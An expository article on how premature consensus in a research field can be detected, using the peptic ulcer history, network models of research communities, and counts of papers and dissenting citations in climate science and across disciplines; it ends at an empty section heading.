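# Detecting premature consensus in research fields by counting papers, citations and dissent

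## What is premature consensus, and what must a measure of it show?

Premature consensus is agreement in a research field that is stronger than the evidence available at the time justifies. Philosophers and historians of science have mostly studied it one episode at a time. Researchers have also begun to look for it across a field's published literature, by counting the papers that rest on the leading hypothesis and those that dispute it, and by studying which papers cite which.

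Philosophers often use the history of peptic ulcers, which are open sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine, as an example of premature consensus. In the middle of the twentieth century, doctors thought ulcers were mainly caused by acid and treated them with antacids and surgery. In the early 1980s, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered *Helicobacter pylori*, the bacterium that is their main cause, and in 2005 they received a Nobel Prize for it. Researchers had already proposed a bacterial cause in the nineteenth century, but the field had dropped the idea. In the usual account, Eddy Palmer, a prominent gastroenterologist, was responsible. In 1954 he reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in their stomach linings. He had used a stain that does not reveal spiral bacteria, but his colleagues believed him and considered the question settled for decades.

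The usual account is probably wrong about Palmer. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, reviewed 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before his study, and found only four that named bacteria as a possible cause. Researchers had largely stopped considering bacteria before Palmer's study. They suggest several earlier reasons for this, without claiming to know which was decisive. Two researchers had each blamed a particular bacterium, but others could not reproduce their results. Surgeons had found that cutting the vagus nerve, which controls acid secretion, seemed to treat ulcers. A wave of ulcers among soldiers in the Second World War had also turned attention to stress.

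None of this ruled out a bacterium. In 1940, Freedberg and Barron had found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and had warned about the choice of stain. Their study was small and inconclusive, and hardly anyone followed it up. In earlier work, Šešelja and Straßer argued that the bacterial hypothesis still deserved pursuit in the 1950s, because specialists at the time could have answered each of the main objections to it. If they are right, the field reached consensus too early.

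By the 1940s many specialists thought that ulcers had several causes at once. They argued over how much weight to give to acid, temperament, heredity and emotional strain, but they agreed in excluding bacteria. Anyone who had asked only whether they shared a single theory of ulcers would have found a lively field and missed this agreement.

### Premature does not mean false

A consensus exists when nearly all researchers in a field, though not necessarily every one, treat a claim as settled. The philosopher Boaz Miller points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013) that a few scientists still deny that HIV causes AIDS, while research, treatment and teaching all proceed on the assumption that it does. It would be odd to say that no consensus exists on this question. A test that required unanimity would almost never find a consensus. Miller calculates that if each of 100 people is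 95 per cent likely to hold a view, the chance that all 100 hold it is about 0.6 per cent, while the chance that at least 90 do is about 99 per cent.

"Treat as settled" is also weaker than "believe". Miller classes scientific consensus as a kind of acceptance, which means taking a claim for granted in one's reasoning. Some eighteenth-century scientists thought heat was an invisible fluid called caloric and others considered the fluid a useful fiction, but both groups reasoned with it. Defining consensus as acceptance suits anyone who works from publications, because a paper is a much better guide to what its authors take for granted than to their private doubts.

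A premature consensus is one that is stronger than the evidence available at the time supports, whether or not the claim later proves true. Miller's example of a lucky belief is a person who reads the time from a broken watch that happens to be right. A field can likewise adopt a claim on thin grounds and turn out to be correct. A consensus can also be false without being premature. Physicists in 1850 accepted Newton's mechanics on excellent evidence, although it is, strictly speaking, false. If *Helicobacter* had turned out to be harmless, the gastroenterologists of 1950 would have been right about bacteria, but their grounds for ignoring them would have been just as weak.

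Whether a consensus was premature depends on what researchers knew, or could have found out, when they stopped investigating the question, not on what anyone learned later.

### Why fields agree early, and what it costs

Some early agreement is useful to a field. Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that most good research is "normal science", in which researchers take a shared framework for granted and work on the puzzles it raises. Researchers who have to defend their foundations in every paper make little progress on the details. They also have little reason to build expensive instruments or make the very precise measurements that eventually expose a framework's failures. Kuhn saw a need for disagreement too. If all scientists applied the same rule to the same evidence, they would all switch theories at the same moment, and nobody would have done the years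 of work a new theory needs before it can be judged.

In 1970, Imre Lakatos described science as a contest between research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its members agree not to question, and a protective belt of secondary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Protecting the core can be sensible. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unseen planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune. But they also proposed a planet called Vulcan to explain why Mercury strayed, and Vulcan does not exist. Lakatos judged a programme by whether its adjustments lead to new predictions that succeed (a progressive programme) or only explain away failures (a degenerating one). This test takes time to apply, and he set no deadline after which loyalty to a programme becomes unreasonable.

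Agreeing early is harmful because researchers stop gathering evidence about the alternatives. They don't run the experiment that would reopen the question because they don't expect it to work.

### Zollman's models

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman showed how premature consensus can arise among researchers who make no mistakes in reasoning. He imagines four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who must choose between an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. Each works on the treatment she thinks is more likely to be better. At the start, they put the probability that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 respectively, so A and B stay with the old treatment while C and D try the new one.

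The new treatment is better, but by chance C and D both get results that count slightly against it. Each result had a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. By Bayes' rule, every researcher who hears of one such result multiplies her odds that the new treatment is better by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. D began with odds of 0.66 to 0.34, about 1.94. One such result lowers them to 1.29, a probability of 0.56, and a second lowers them to 0.86, a probability of 0.46.

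| Researcher | Belief at the start | After her own result only | After hearing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.33 (no result of her own) | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.49 (no result of her own) | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

Once they have all talked, nobody thinks the new treatment is more likely to be better, so nobody tries it again. Work on the old treatment gives no information about the new one, so the error is permanent. If D had not heard about C's result, she would have run a second trial, which might have corrected the first. The probability of this double bad luck is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, so it is not rare.

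Zollman then simulated larger groups, using a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each researcher starts with a random belief, works on the option she favours, and updates on her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. A run ends when everyone has gone back to the old method, or when everyone is more than 99.99 per cent sure that the new one is better. Zollman compared three patterns of communication: a cycle, in which each researcher hears from two neighbours; a wheel, which is a cycle with one member connected to everybody; and a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone else. In 10,000 runs at each group size, groups connected in a cycle found the better method most often and those in a complete network least often. When groups in a complete network did find it, though, they were much the fastest.

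He then tested every possible network of three to six researchers. A network's density, the share of possible connections that exist, predicted failure better than any other common statistic. In a sparse network, a run of unlucky results reaches only a few researchers, and somebody elsewhere keeps working on the option that produced them. When only one researcher was still pursuing the new method, a complete network of six was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to have nobody pursuing it in the next round.

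Three years later Zollman published a more general version, in which both options are uncertain and researchers differ in how firmly they hold their first opinions. The sparse network again did better when opinions were loosely held. It did worse when they were very firm, because stubborn people do not drop an option too soon and need all the evidence they can get. Communities that were both stubborn and poorly informed often failed to agree within the 10,000 rounds he allowed. On this account, communities benefit from transient diversity, a spread of effort that lasts long enough to test the options and then ends. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2022) stresses that diversity is harmful when it fails to end, since the mechanisms that sustain it can stop researchers from agreeing promptly on a theory that works.

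### How far the models reach

Zollman had reported that the ranking of his three networks survived changes in the payoffs. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) found that the benefit of sparse communication holds only for some parameter values. It partly depends on the size of the gap between the treatments. If ten researchers each run 1,000 trials a round, and a new treatment works 50.1 per cent of the time against 50 per cent for the old one, the cycle gets the right answer in about 97 per cent of runs and the complete network in about 89 per cent. The advantage shrinks as the gap widens, because misleading results become rare and sharing everything mostly saves time. The danger of premature consensus is greatest when the data barely separate the options, and a field seldom knows beforehand whether it is in that position.

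In a review of this literature, Zollman (2025) now writes that a network's structure has no simple relationship to what its members come to believe.

A different kind of model does show the trade-off between speed and exploration. In *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026) represent a research strategy as a list of yes-or-no decisions, where the value of each decision depends on the others. Simulated teams improve their lists by changing one decision or by copying their most successful neighbour. When teams copied more, they improved faster early on but explored less later, so communities settled sooner on strategies that were merely decent. Fazelpour and colleagues also added an AI system that gives every team the same advice. It helped when the problem split into nearly separate parts and the teams relied on it only moderately. Otherwise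 it produced premature convergence.

Radomski and colleagues raise a more awkward problem for Zollman's account by challenging its main example. Zollman had cited Palmer's study as a misleading result that spread too widely, but if the bacterial hypothesis was already dormant by 1943, the study cannot be why researchers abandoned it. Radomski and colleagues doubt that another example will be easy to find, because a result that reaches everybody also reaches the people most likely to spot its flaws. The usual outcome is a controversy, which keeps both hypotheses under consideration. The other famous cases of neglected truth, Mendel's genetics and Wegener's continental drift, do not seem to have resulted from too much communication either.

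The models show that premature consensus can arise without dogma, fraud or stupidity. How often this happens is an open question, and dense connections alone are not enough reason to suspect a field of premature consensus.

### When agreement reflects knowledge

Miller argues that an outsider who cannot independently check a claim may infer that it is true from a consensus when knowledge is the best explanation of the agreement. He gives three conditions that together make knowledge the best explanation, and each can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

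Social calibration requires that the parties agree on the same thing. They must share standards of evidence, formal methods and a basic picture of what they are studying, though they may interpret it differently. Miller's example of failure is the document adopted at the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo. According to the analysis he cites, delegates could all sign it because terms such as "family planning" could be read in different ways.

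The second condition is apparent consilience of evidence, which means that several kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion and nobody is ignoring or suppressing contrary evidence. For example, a pattern that appears under several types of microscope is less likely to come from a quirk of one instrument. Miller asks only for *apparent* consilience because experts have no agreed method for combining different kinds of evidence, and reasonable people can weigh the same evidence differently.

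Miller's third condition is social diversity. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not cause lung cancer, supported by both epidemiology and chemistry. Then it emerges that tobacco companies paid for all the studies. The evidence looks as consilient as before, but the funding now explains the agreement better than knowledge does. Critics might reply that science produced good theories for centuries while it excluded most of humanity. Miller answers that some of those theories deserved less confidence than they received, because nobody present would have thought of the alternatives.

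One central disagreement is over how likely people are to agree for unrelated bad reasons. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker thinks it improbable that a large and varied group would converge on a view unless its members knew something. Miriam Solomon thinks groups regularly converge without such knowledge, and that a consensus is justified only when one theory has all of the empirical success, which is rare. Miller sides with Solomon on the first point and offers as proof the ulcer case, in which Palmer's standing, the belief that stomachs are too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies' interest in a chronic disease all pushed people toward the same view. Palmer's role needs revising in light of the later count, but the reasons Radomski and colleagues give instead (failed replications, a surgical success and a war) are just as unrelated to one another, so they support Miller's point rather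 well.

A consensus that fails Miller's conditions may still be warranted and true, but the agreement adds nothing to the evidence behind it. Failing the conditions is slightly different from being premature, because a socially narrow field may still have excellent evidence. We can therefore learn little about the quality of an agreement by measuring only its extent.

### The three things to establish

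A measure of premature consensus must show that one hypothesis dominates the field, that dissent from it is rare, and that the evidence does not justify either the dominance or the lack of dissent.

Dominance alone does not show premature consensus, because most researchers may work within one hypothesis while a vigorous minority still attacks it. Scarce dissent alone does not show it either. Few papers dispute a hypothesis that nobody cares about, and almost none dispute the well-established finding that HIV causes AIDS. Researchers may also disagree in private but not in public. Miller cites the historian John Beatty on a 1956 report by leading American geneticists about the effects of atomic radiation. The geneticists disagreed sharply about safe doses but presented a united front in the report, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject.

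Dominance and dissent both appear in what researchers write, so in principle they can be counted. Researchers do this with a corpus, the set of documents that a study counts. Radomski and colleagues built theirs by searching PubMed, a database of medical literature, for English-language papers with a subject tag for the causes of peptic ulcer. The search found 184 papers. They could obtain 163, one of which had the wrong tag. Choices like these limit the result. Most of the papers came from the United States, and software alone had assigned many of the tags, so the search may have missed some papers on bacteria.

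Content analysis uses written rules to sort the texts in a corpus into defined categories, so that the categories can be counted. In a simple example, the ulcer study, a program searched each paper for the letters "bacter" and "spiroch" (for spirochetes, a group of spiral bacteria), and the researchers then read every match in context to decide whether it concerned a bacterial cause. A wider search of PubMed for the same years shows why the reading was necessary. Ten records mentioned both peptic ulcers and bacteria, but most of them were about something else, such as infections that follow a perforated ulcer.

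Measures of consensus also use citations, which are references in one paper to another work. Databases record these in bulk, so researchers can count how often later papers refer to a given study or map which groups of papers refer to each other. But they can't tell from a citation alone what its author thought of the work. Palmer cited Freedberg and Barron's 1940 paper, in which they warned about stains, and still used the wrong stain. Radomski and colleagues wanted to trace who later cited Palmer, but the citation records for the 1950s and 1960s were too sparse.

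Their count is strong evidence that dissent was rare. Four papers in 162 is about 2.5 per cent, and only one of the four discussed bacteria in any detail. The count is weaker evidence that the acid theory was dominant. The letters "acid" appear in 145 of the papers, but a paper can mention acid without blaming it for ulcers. The count cannot show whether the evidence justified the neglect of bacteria, so they turned to the earlier reconstruction by Šešelja and Straßer, who had gone through the objections of the 1950s one by one and asked what a supporter of the bacterial hypothesis could have replied.

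## How do researchers count the share of papers that rest on one hypothesis?

Researchers use content analysis to measure a hypothesis's share of a literature. They choose a corpus, decide which part of each paper to read, and write a codebook of rules for assigning each text to a category. Ideally, two or more people then apply the rules separately, and someone checks how well they agree. The choices at each step can change the result substantially.

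The best-developed example is the literature on whether humans are causing global warming, where researchers have made the count several times and argued over nearly every step. This is not a suspected case of premature consensus. The economist Richard Tol criticized the best-known count, but even he wrote in *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the literature* (2014) that he had no doubt the literature overwhelmingly supports a human cause.

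In 2004 the historian of science Naomi Oreskes reported that none of 928 abstracts from 1993 to 2003 disagreed with the view that human activity had probably caused most of the recent warming. A team led by John Cook, founder of the climate website Skeptical Science, examined 11,944 abstracts for *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013) and found that 97.1 per cent of those that took a position agreed that humans are causing global warming. Lynas, Houlton and Perry repeated the exercise on later papers in *Greater than 99% consensus on human caused climate change* (2021) and put the agreement above 99 per cent.

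### Choosing the corpus

Researchers usually build a corpus by searching a database for a phrase. Oreskes searched for "global climate change", but her essay gave the phrase as "climate change", which *Science* corrected in an *Erratum* (2005).

Dropping one word from a search can greatly change which papers are counted. Cook's team searched the Web of Science, an index of journals, for "global climate change" or "global warming". Tol got 13,458 papers when he repeated that search in 2013, and 53,359 when he dropped "global" from "global climate change". The smaller set had a different mix of disciplines and contained only 17 of the 50 most cited papers in the larger one. Tol concluded that the smaller set was unrepresentative, but could not say which way this biased the result.

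Lynas and colleagues used the wider phrase and found 88,125 papers added to the index between 2012 and November 2020. They report that Cook's phrases would have missed most of the sceptical papers they found. This would show bias only if the phrases missed a larger share of the sceptical papers than of the rest, because a search that misses most papers will miss most sceptical ones too.

Reading all 88,125 abstracts was impractical, so Lynas and colleagues drew a random sample of 3,000. Such a sample works well for estimating a large share but poorly for finding rare papers, and it contained only four that rejected a human cause. They therefore also ran a targeted search. Software identified words that were unusually common in the sceptical papers from Cook's corpus, such as "cosmic" and "rays", and ranked the full set of papers by them. The top 1,000 included 28 sceptical papers, one of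 which was already in the random sample. Scaling up the random sample gives an estimate of nearly 120 sceptical papers in the full set, so the targeted search probably missed most of them, though an estimate based on four papers is very uncertain.

### What the coders read

All three teams coded abstracts. Abstracts are short and easy to obtain, and coders can read thousands of them. Cook's raters saw only the title and abstract, with the authors, journal and date hidden, and placed each one on a seven-level scale:

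1. It states that humans are the main cause of recent warming.
2. It states that humans are causing warming, without saying how much, or treats this as a known fact.
3. It implies that humans are causing warming, for example by recommending that soils store carbon to limit climate change.
4. It takes no position. (The team later split off the few abstracts that call the cause uncertain.)
5. It implies that the human contribution is minimal.
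6. It explicitly rejects or minimises a human cause, without a figure.
7. It states that humans cause less than half of the warming.

A codebook has to fix the exact claim, because small changes in wording change who agrees with it. *Consensus on consensus* (Cook, Oreskes and colleagues, 2016) describes a survey of American meteorologists in which 78 per cent of the climate specialists said that humans caused most of the warming of the past 150 years, while 93 per cent were convinced that humans had contributed to it. Levels 2 and 3 of Cook's scale do not separate these two claims. *Ninety-Nine Percent* (2023), a critique of Lynas and colleagues' count, makes the same fair complaint about their version of the scale.

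Coders can also read the conclusions or the full text. Conclusions show what a paper claims to have found, but authors tend to state their assumptions in the introduction. Full texts contain both but take much longer to read. Cook's team avoided that work by asking authors to rate their own papers in full. Only 14 per cent of those they wrote to replied, but the replies covered 2,142 papers. Raters who read only the abstracts had counted 791 of these as endorsing a human cause and 12 as rejecting it, while the authors counted 1,342 and 39. Reading only abstracts had therefore missed many endorsements, and a larger share of the rejections than of the endorsements. Among papers with a stated position, endorsement fell slightly, from 98.5 to 97.2 per cent.

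### Whether the coders agree

Researchers have two people code at least some of the texts using the same rules, because disagreement between them means that either the rules or the text is unclear. They then report the intercoder reliability, which is how much the coders agree after correcting for chance agreement.

Suppose two coders read 100 abstracts and mark each as "endorses" or "does not endorse". Both mark the same 20 as endorsing and the same 60 as not endorsing. They split over the other 20, ten each way. They agree on 80 per cent of the abstracts, which sounds good. But each coder marked 30 abstracts as endorsing, so if they had handed out their labels at random, they would both have said "endorses" 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both "does not endorse" 49 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7). Luck alone would produce 58 per cent agreement. Cohen's kappa is the agreement above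 this level, divided by the most that the coders could have achieved above it:

κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than luck would give.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The observed disagreement is 0.20. The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all 200 (60 "endorses" and 140 "does not endorse") would differ. That is 2 × 60 × 140 / (200 × 199), or about 0.42, which gives an alpha of about 0.53. In a case this simple, the two statistics barely differ. Alpha is more useful when there are several coders, when some of them skipped some texts, or when the categories have an order. With ordered categories, it can treat a confusion between levels 1 and 2 as less serious than one between 1 and 7. Krippendorff's rule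 of thumb is to rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.67 and 0.80.

Raw agreement is especially misleading for rare categories, and dissent is rare in a field close to consensus. If two coders each mark two abstracts in 100 as rejecting the hypothesis, but have none of these in common, they agree on 96 per cent of the abstracts even though they never agree on which ones dissent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is then slightly below zero.

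In Cook's project, two volunteers rated each abstract, and they disagreed at first on a third of the endorsement ratings. After comparing their reasons, they still disagreed on 16 per cent, and a third person decided those. In the later study, Lynas did all the rating himself, so his ratings can't be compared with anyone else's. *Ninety-Nine Percent* tested the scale on 50 papers with two raters, who chose the same level for only 42 per cent of the papers (kappa 0.19). This agreement is poor, but ordinary abstracts would probably be easier to rate, because all 50 papers reject the mainstream view and many of their abstracts do not say so plainly.

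Tol reports an even lower kappa, 0.10, between the abstract ratings and the authors' ratings of their own papers. The raters had read the abstracts while the authors were judging whole papers, so this figure doesn't really measure intercoder reliability.

Even high reliability would not have shown that the ratings were correct, since two coders with the same preconceptions can make the same mistakes. Cook's volunteers came from a website that defends the consensus, and the team acknowledged that this could have made them more likely to rate papers as endorsing it. In *Comment on ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’* (2016), Tol complained that the team had not tested for systematic differences between raters or explained how it kept them independent. Cook and colleagues answered that none of this affected the percentage they had calculated, and pointed to the ratings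 scientists gave their own papers, which produced almost the same percentage.

### Tol's criticism and the reply

Tol's best-known claim is that the true figure could be 91 per cent. He estimated from the early disagreements that 6.7 per cent of the final ratings were still wrong. He then assumed that correcting them would shift papers between levels as the team's earlier corrections had, and applied the same pattern of correction to every level.

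Cook, Nuccitelli and colleagues (2014), in *Reply to ‘Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming’*, showed that Tol's calculation creates about 300 rejecting papers that do not exist. Nearly all of them come from the 7,930 abstracts with no position. In the actual ratings, only 1.8 per cent of the disagreements over such abstracts ended in a rejection. When the team repeated the calculation with the corrections they had observed at each level, the result stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 97.1 per cent.

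The reply is right on this point. Cook's corpus contained 78 rejecting abstracts and about a hundred times as many silent ones. If coders misclassified 1 per cent of the silent abstracts as rejecting, they would double the apparent dissent.

Tol also found that the average rating drifted as the work went on. Cook and colleagues replied that the average mostly follows the number of abstracts rated as having no position and is almost unrelated to the consensus percentage, which showed no drift. This is a good defence of the 97 per cent figure. But it also suggests that the raters' line between endorsing and taking no position moved during the project, so the share of *all* abstracts that endorse a human cause (32.6 per cent), which is needed to measure how much of a field rests on a hypothesis, is less reliable.

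Tol's objection about subject matter is harder to answer, and the published reply does not address it. Most of the abstracts dealt with the effects of warming or with policies to limit it. Among those that took a position, about 99 per cent endorsed a human cause. The figure was 92.8 per cent for papers on measurement, modelling, basic climate science and past climates combined. As Tol says, an expert on carbon taxes has no special knowledge of why the planet is warming. Papers on effects and policy show how widely a field relies on a hypothesis, but they add very little evidence that it is true.

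A change in the mix of subjects can also create a false trend. Endorsement appeared to rise between 1991 and 2011, but Tol found no significant rise among papers on effects and policy or among the rest. Papers on effects and policy, where endorsement was always higher, had become a larger share of the total.

### What silence means

Suppose that of 1,000 abstracts, 300 endorse a hypothesis, 6 reject it and 694 take no position, which is close to the proportions Cook's team found. Endorsement is then 98 per cent of the abstracts that take a position (300 out of 306), but 30 per cent of all abstracts. If every abstract that does not reject the hypothesis counts as endorsing it, the figure is 99.4 per cent. The three percentages differ only because they rest on different assumptions about the 694 abstracts that take no position.

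Silence about a theory in an abstract is not evidence of doubt, because scientists mostly write about open questions and an abstract has no room for what every reader already accepts. Skuce (2017), in *Does it matter if the consensus on anthropogenic global warming is 97%*, describes a test of this on plate tectonics, the theory that the Earth's crust consists of moving plates. He and his colleagues, several of them from Cook's team, rated 265 abstracts that the journal *Geology* published in 2015. None stated that the theory is true and none rejected it. About a quarter took it for granted, for example by mentioning subduction, and the rest took no position. Measuring support as the share of all papers that endorse a theory would therefore imply that only about a quarter of geologists accept plate tectonics, the basic theory of modern geology.

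The share of papers that state a claim can fall as the claim becomes settled. In Cook's corpus, the share of papers with no position rose by almost one percentage point a year. But that share can also rise because a field has changed its subject or because dissenters keep quiet, so the rise alone doesn't show that a consensus is forming.

The geologist James Powell proposed counting only the papers that reject a hypothesis and treating all the rest as accepting it. Lynas and colleagues prefer this method, arguing that researchers who doubted that humans cause warming would be unlikely to keep publishing studies of its effects without ever raising the question of its cause. After removing papers that were not about climate science, they had 2,718 abstracts, of which 845 endorsed a human cause, 1,869 took no position and 4 rejected it. Agreement was 99.85 per cent by Powell's rule and 99.53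 per cent by Cook's.

Skuce, who thinks the climate consensus is overwhelming, calls Powell's rule circular because it assumes the near-universal agreement it is supposed to measure. *Ninety-Nine Percent* makes the same criticism of Lynas and colleagues. The rule does little harm in climate science, where surveys of scientists provide separate evidence that most authors who state no position agree with the consensus. But it would be useless for finding a neglected idea. Hardly any papers on ulcers from 1943 to 1953 discussed a bacterial cause, so few can have rejected one outright. Powell's rule would therefore count nearly all the papers as accepting that bacteria cause ulcers.

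Some papers whose abstracts take no position do reject the mainstream view. *Ninety-Nine Percent* examined 50 papers that were already known to reject it or came from well-known sceptics, and confirmed the rejection by reading each paper in full. Raters who used only the abstracts gave 54 per cent of these papers a rating that Lynas and colleagues would have counted as agreement. The suggested reason is that authors tone down their abstracts to avoid provoking reviewers.

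*Ninety-Nine Percent* itself says this does not mean that half of all silent papers are sceptical. As a rough estimate, if abstracts conceal 54 per cent of sceptical papers, the four that Lynas and colleagues found imply about nine in the sample, which would raise dissent from 0.15 to about 0.3 per cent. The 50 papers were not a random selection, so the true rate of concealment could be higher or lower, but it would have to be very high to make dissent a substantial share of the sample. It might be that high in a field where researchers feared reviewers more.

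### Endorsing, assuming, and working on the subject

A paper can endorse a hypothesis by stating that it is true, assume it by relying on it without arguing for it, or address the same subject without doing either. For example, a paper that attributes recent warming to greenhouse gases endorses a human cause, while one that recommends storing carbon in soil to slow climate change assumes it. A paper on how to measure the thickness of polar ice by radar may do neither.

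The dominance share (the fraction of a field's papers that assume or endorse one hypothesis) depends heavily on where coders draw these lines. Cook and colleagues give the number of abstracts at each level, so the effect is easy to calculate:

| What counts as agreement | Number of abstracts | Counted against | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that humans are the main cause | 64 | all 11,944 | 0.5% |
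| Any explicit endorsement | 986 | all 11,944 | 8.3% |
| Explicit or implicit endorsement | 3,896 | all 11,944 | 32.6% |
| Explicit or implicit endorsement | 3,896 | the 4,014 not rated "no position" | 97.1% |
| Anything except rejection or stated uncertainty | 11,826 | all 11,944 | 99.0% |

The choice of codebook can change the share just as much, even for the same papers. Oreskes counted 75 per cent of her abstracts as accepting the consensus because she assumed that papers on the effects of climate change and on ways to limit it accept the consensus implicitly. Cook's team applied their stricter rules to 894 abstracts from nearly the same search and found that 28 per cent endorsed the consensus.

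Assumption is the important category for detecting premature consensus. A field has stopped questioning a hypothesis when its members build on it without comment, and a count of explicit endorsements will miss most of these papers. Assumption also requires the most judgement from coders. Lynas and colleagues decided that any abstract that mentions scenarios of future emissions explicitly endorses a human cause, but another team could reasonably have called that implicit. One workable rule is to ask whether the paper's reasoning would still hold if the hypothesis were false. The case for storing carbon in soil to slow warming would fail if carbon dioxide did not warm the planet, but the radar measurements would be unaffected.

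The share of papers that endorse a hypothesis is also different from the share of researchers who accept it. Cook's corpus includes 22 abstracts by the climate scientist James Hansen, one of the best-known proponents of a human cause. The raters put ten of them in the explicit levels and six in the implicit one, and decided that the other six, including one about the effect of a volcanic eruption, took no position.

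### Measuring concentration

A dominance share describes only the leading hypothesis. When the rest of the field matters too, researchers can borrow the Herfindahl index, which economists use to measure how far a few firms control a market. It is the sum of the squared shares. If 70 per cent of papers rest on one hypothesis, 20 per cent on another and 10 per cent on a third, the index is

0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.54

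This value, 0.54, is the probability that two papers picked at random (with the same paper allowed twice) rest on the same hypothesis. Its inverse, 1/0.54 ≈ 1.9, is the effective number of hypotheses. Although the field has three hypotheses, it is slightly more concentrated than one split evenly between two. The effective number would be 3 if all three had equal shares, and 1 if every paper rested on the same hypothesis.

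The shares in the index must add up to one, so coders must first decide how to count papers that state no hypothesis and papers that rest on two. The index also barely reflects rare dissent, because squaring shrinks small shares to almost nothing. A field split 98 to 2 has an effective number of 1.04, compared with 1 for a field with no dissent.

A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as a separate hypothesis. If the coders divide the leading hypothesis in the example into two variants with 35 per cent each, the effective number rises from 1.9 to 3.4, although nobody in the field has changed their mind.

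## How do researchers count dissent, and why is it so rare?

Researchers usually measure dissent by looking at citing sentences, the sentences in which a paper refers to another work. Scientists who think an earlier result is wrong often say so there, and software can extract these sentences from millions of papers. Some teams then search for phrases that signal disagreement, while others train a program to detect it using sentences that people have labelled. Both methods find very little dissent, though the rates in the two best-known counts differ about eightfold.

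### Searching for phrases

Lamers, Boyack and colleagues made the larger of these counts in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature* (2021). They extracted about 145 million sentences containing citations from nearly 4.8 million English-language papers published in Elsevier journals from 1998 to 2016.

They counted two kinds of statement as disagreement and combined them in their totals. In paper-level disagreement, the citing authors' own finding or assumption conflicts with the cited work, as when they report that coffee does not cause cancer and cite a study that found it does. In community-level disagreement, the citing authors report a controversy without taking a side, for instance by citing a review that calls the link between coffee and cancer disputed.

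The search began with 13 signal terms and their variants, such as "controversy", "contradict" and "refute". These words alone matched 3.1 per cent of the sentences, but many of the matches were unrelated to scientific disagreement. The team therefore also searched for each signal term within four words of a filter term. The filter terms came in four sets, for studies ("literature", "previous work"), ideas ("theory", "hypothesis"), methods ("model", "technique") and results ("findings", "evidence"). The 13 signal terms, each used alone and with each of the four sets, made 65 queries.

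To find out which queries worked, the authors read about 50 randomly chosen sentences from each, more than 3,000 in all. Two of them judged each sentence without seeing the text around it. They agreed on 85.5 per cent of the sentences, and both accepted 61.6 per cent as real disagreement. The team kept a query if both readers had accepted at least 80 per cent of its sentences, and 23 queries passed:

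| Signal term | Queries that passed, out of five |
|---|---|
| no consensus; controversy | 5 each |
| debate | 4 |
| disagree; contradict | 2 each |
| contrary; contrast; conflict; disprove; questionable | 1 each |
| challenge; differ; refute | 0 |

Filter terms made a large difference for some words. Both readers accepted 20 per cent of the sentences that contained "contrast" alone, but 80 per cent of those in which it appeared near a filter term such as "theory".

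The 23 queries matched 455,625 citing sentences, a dissent rate of 0.31 per cent. With a looser threshold of 70 per cent, 13 more queries pass and the rate rises to about 0.39 per cent. Neither figure estimates all the dissent in science, because the team preferred missing real disagreements to including false ones and its word lists were incomplete. One of the journal's reviewers noticed that the filter terms for studies did not include "research". Lamers and colleagues say the strength of their method is in comparing fields.

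Most of the 455,625 sentences probably report a dispute without taking part in it. "Controversy" and "debate" account for up to two thirds of the total, and authors typically use those words to describe the state of a question. The reviewers also commented that an author who cites a paper on a controversy usually agrees with it. The count is therefore a poor way to identify papers that researchers think are wrong. This may matter less in a search for premature consensus, since researchers who still call a question controversial have not treated it as settled.

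### Differences between fields

The dissent rate in the social sciences and humanities was about ten times the rate in mathematics and computer science:

| Field | Citing sentences that signal disagreement |
|---|---|
| Social sciences and humanities | 0.61% |
| Biomedical and health sciences | 0.41% |
| Life and earth sciences | 0.29% |
| Physical sciences and engineering | 0.15% |
| Mathematics and computer science | 0.06% |

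How often researchers dissent depends partly on their subject matter. Within each broad field, dissent tended to be more common in specialties that deal with social questions, such as health policy and transport. It was also common where researchers study the distant past and cannot easily run experiments. Many of the most disputed papers in the corpus concern how one ancient block of crust beneath northern China formed. Dissent also depends on a field's customs. Scholars in many humanities fields present their arguments in direct opposition to earlier ones, while mathematicians can often add to a theory without contradicting anyone.

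A dissent rate of 0.06 per cent would be startling in sociology but is ordinary in mathematics, so a low rate is not suspicious in itself. Comparing a field with its own past is more informative. In the physical sciences and engineering, the rate fell from one citing sentence in 529 in 2000 to one in 809 in 2015, a drop of 35 per cent. Lamers and colleagues suggest that these fields may have entered a period of Kuhn's normal science, or that larger teams have to settle their differences before they publish. Their data are not enough to determine which explanation is right, or whether the growing agreement was justified.

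### Words that mislead the search

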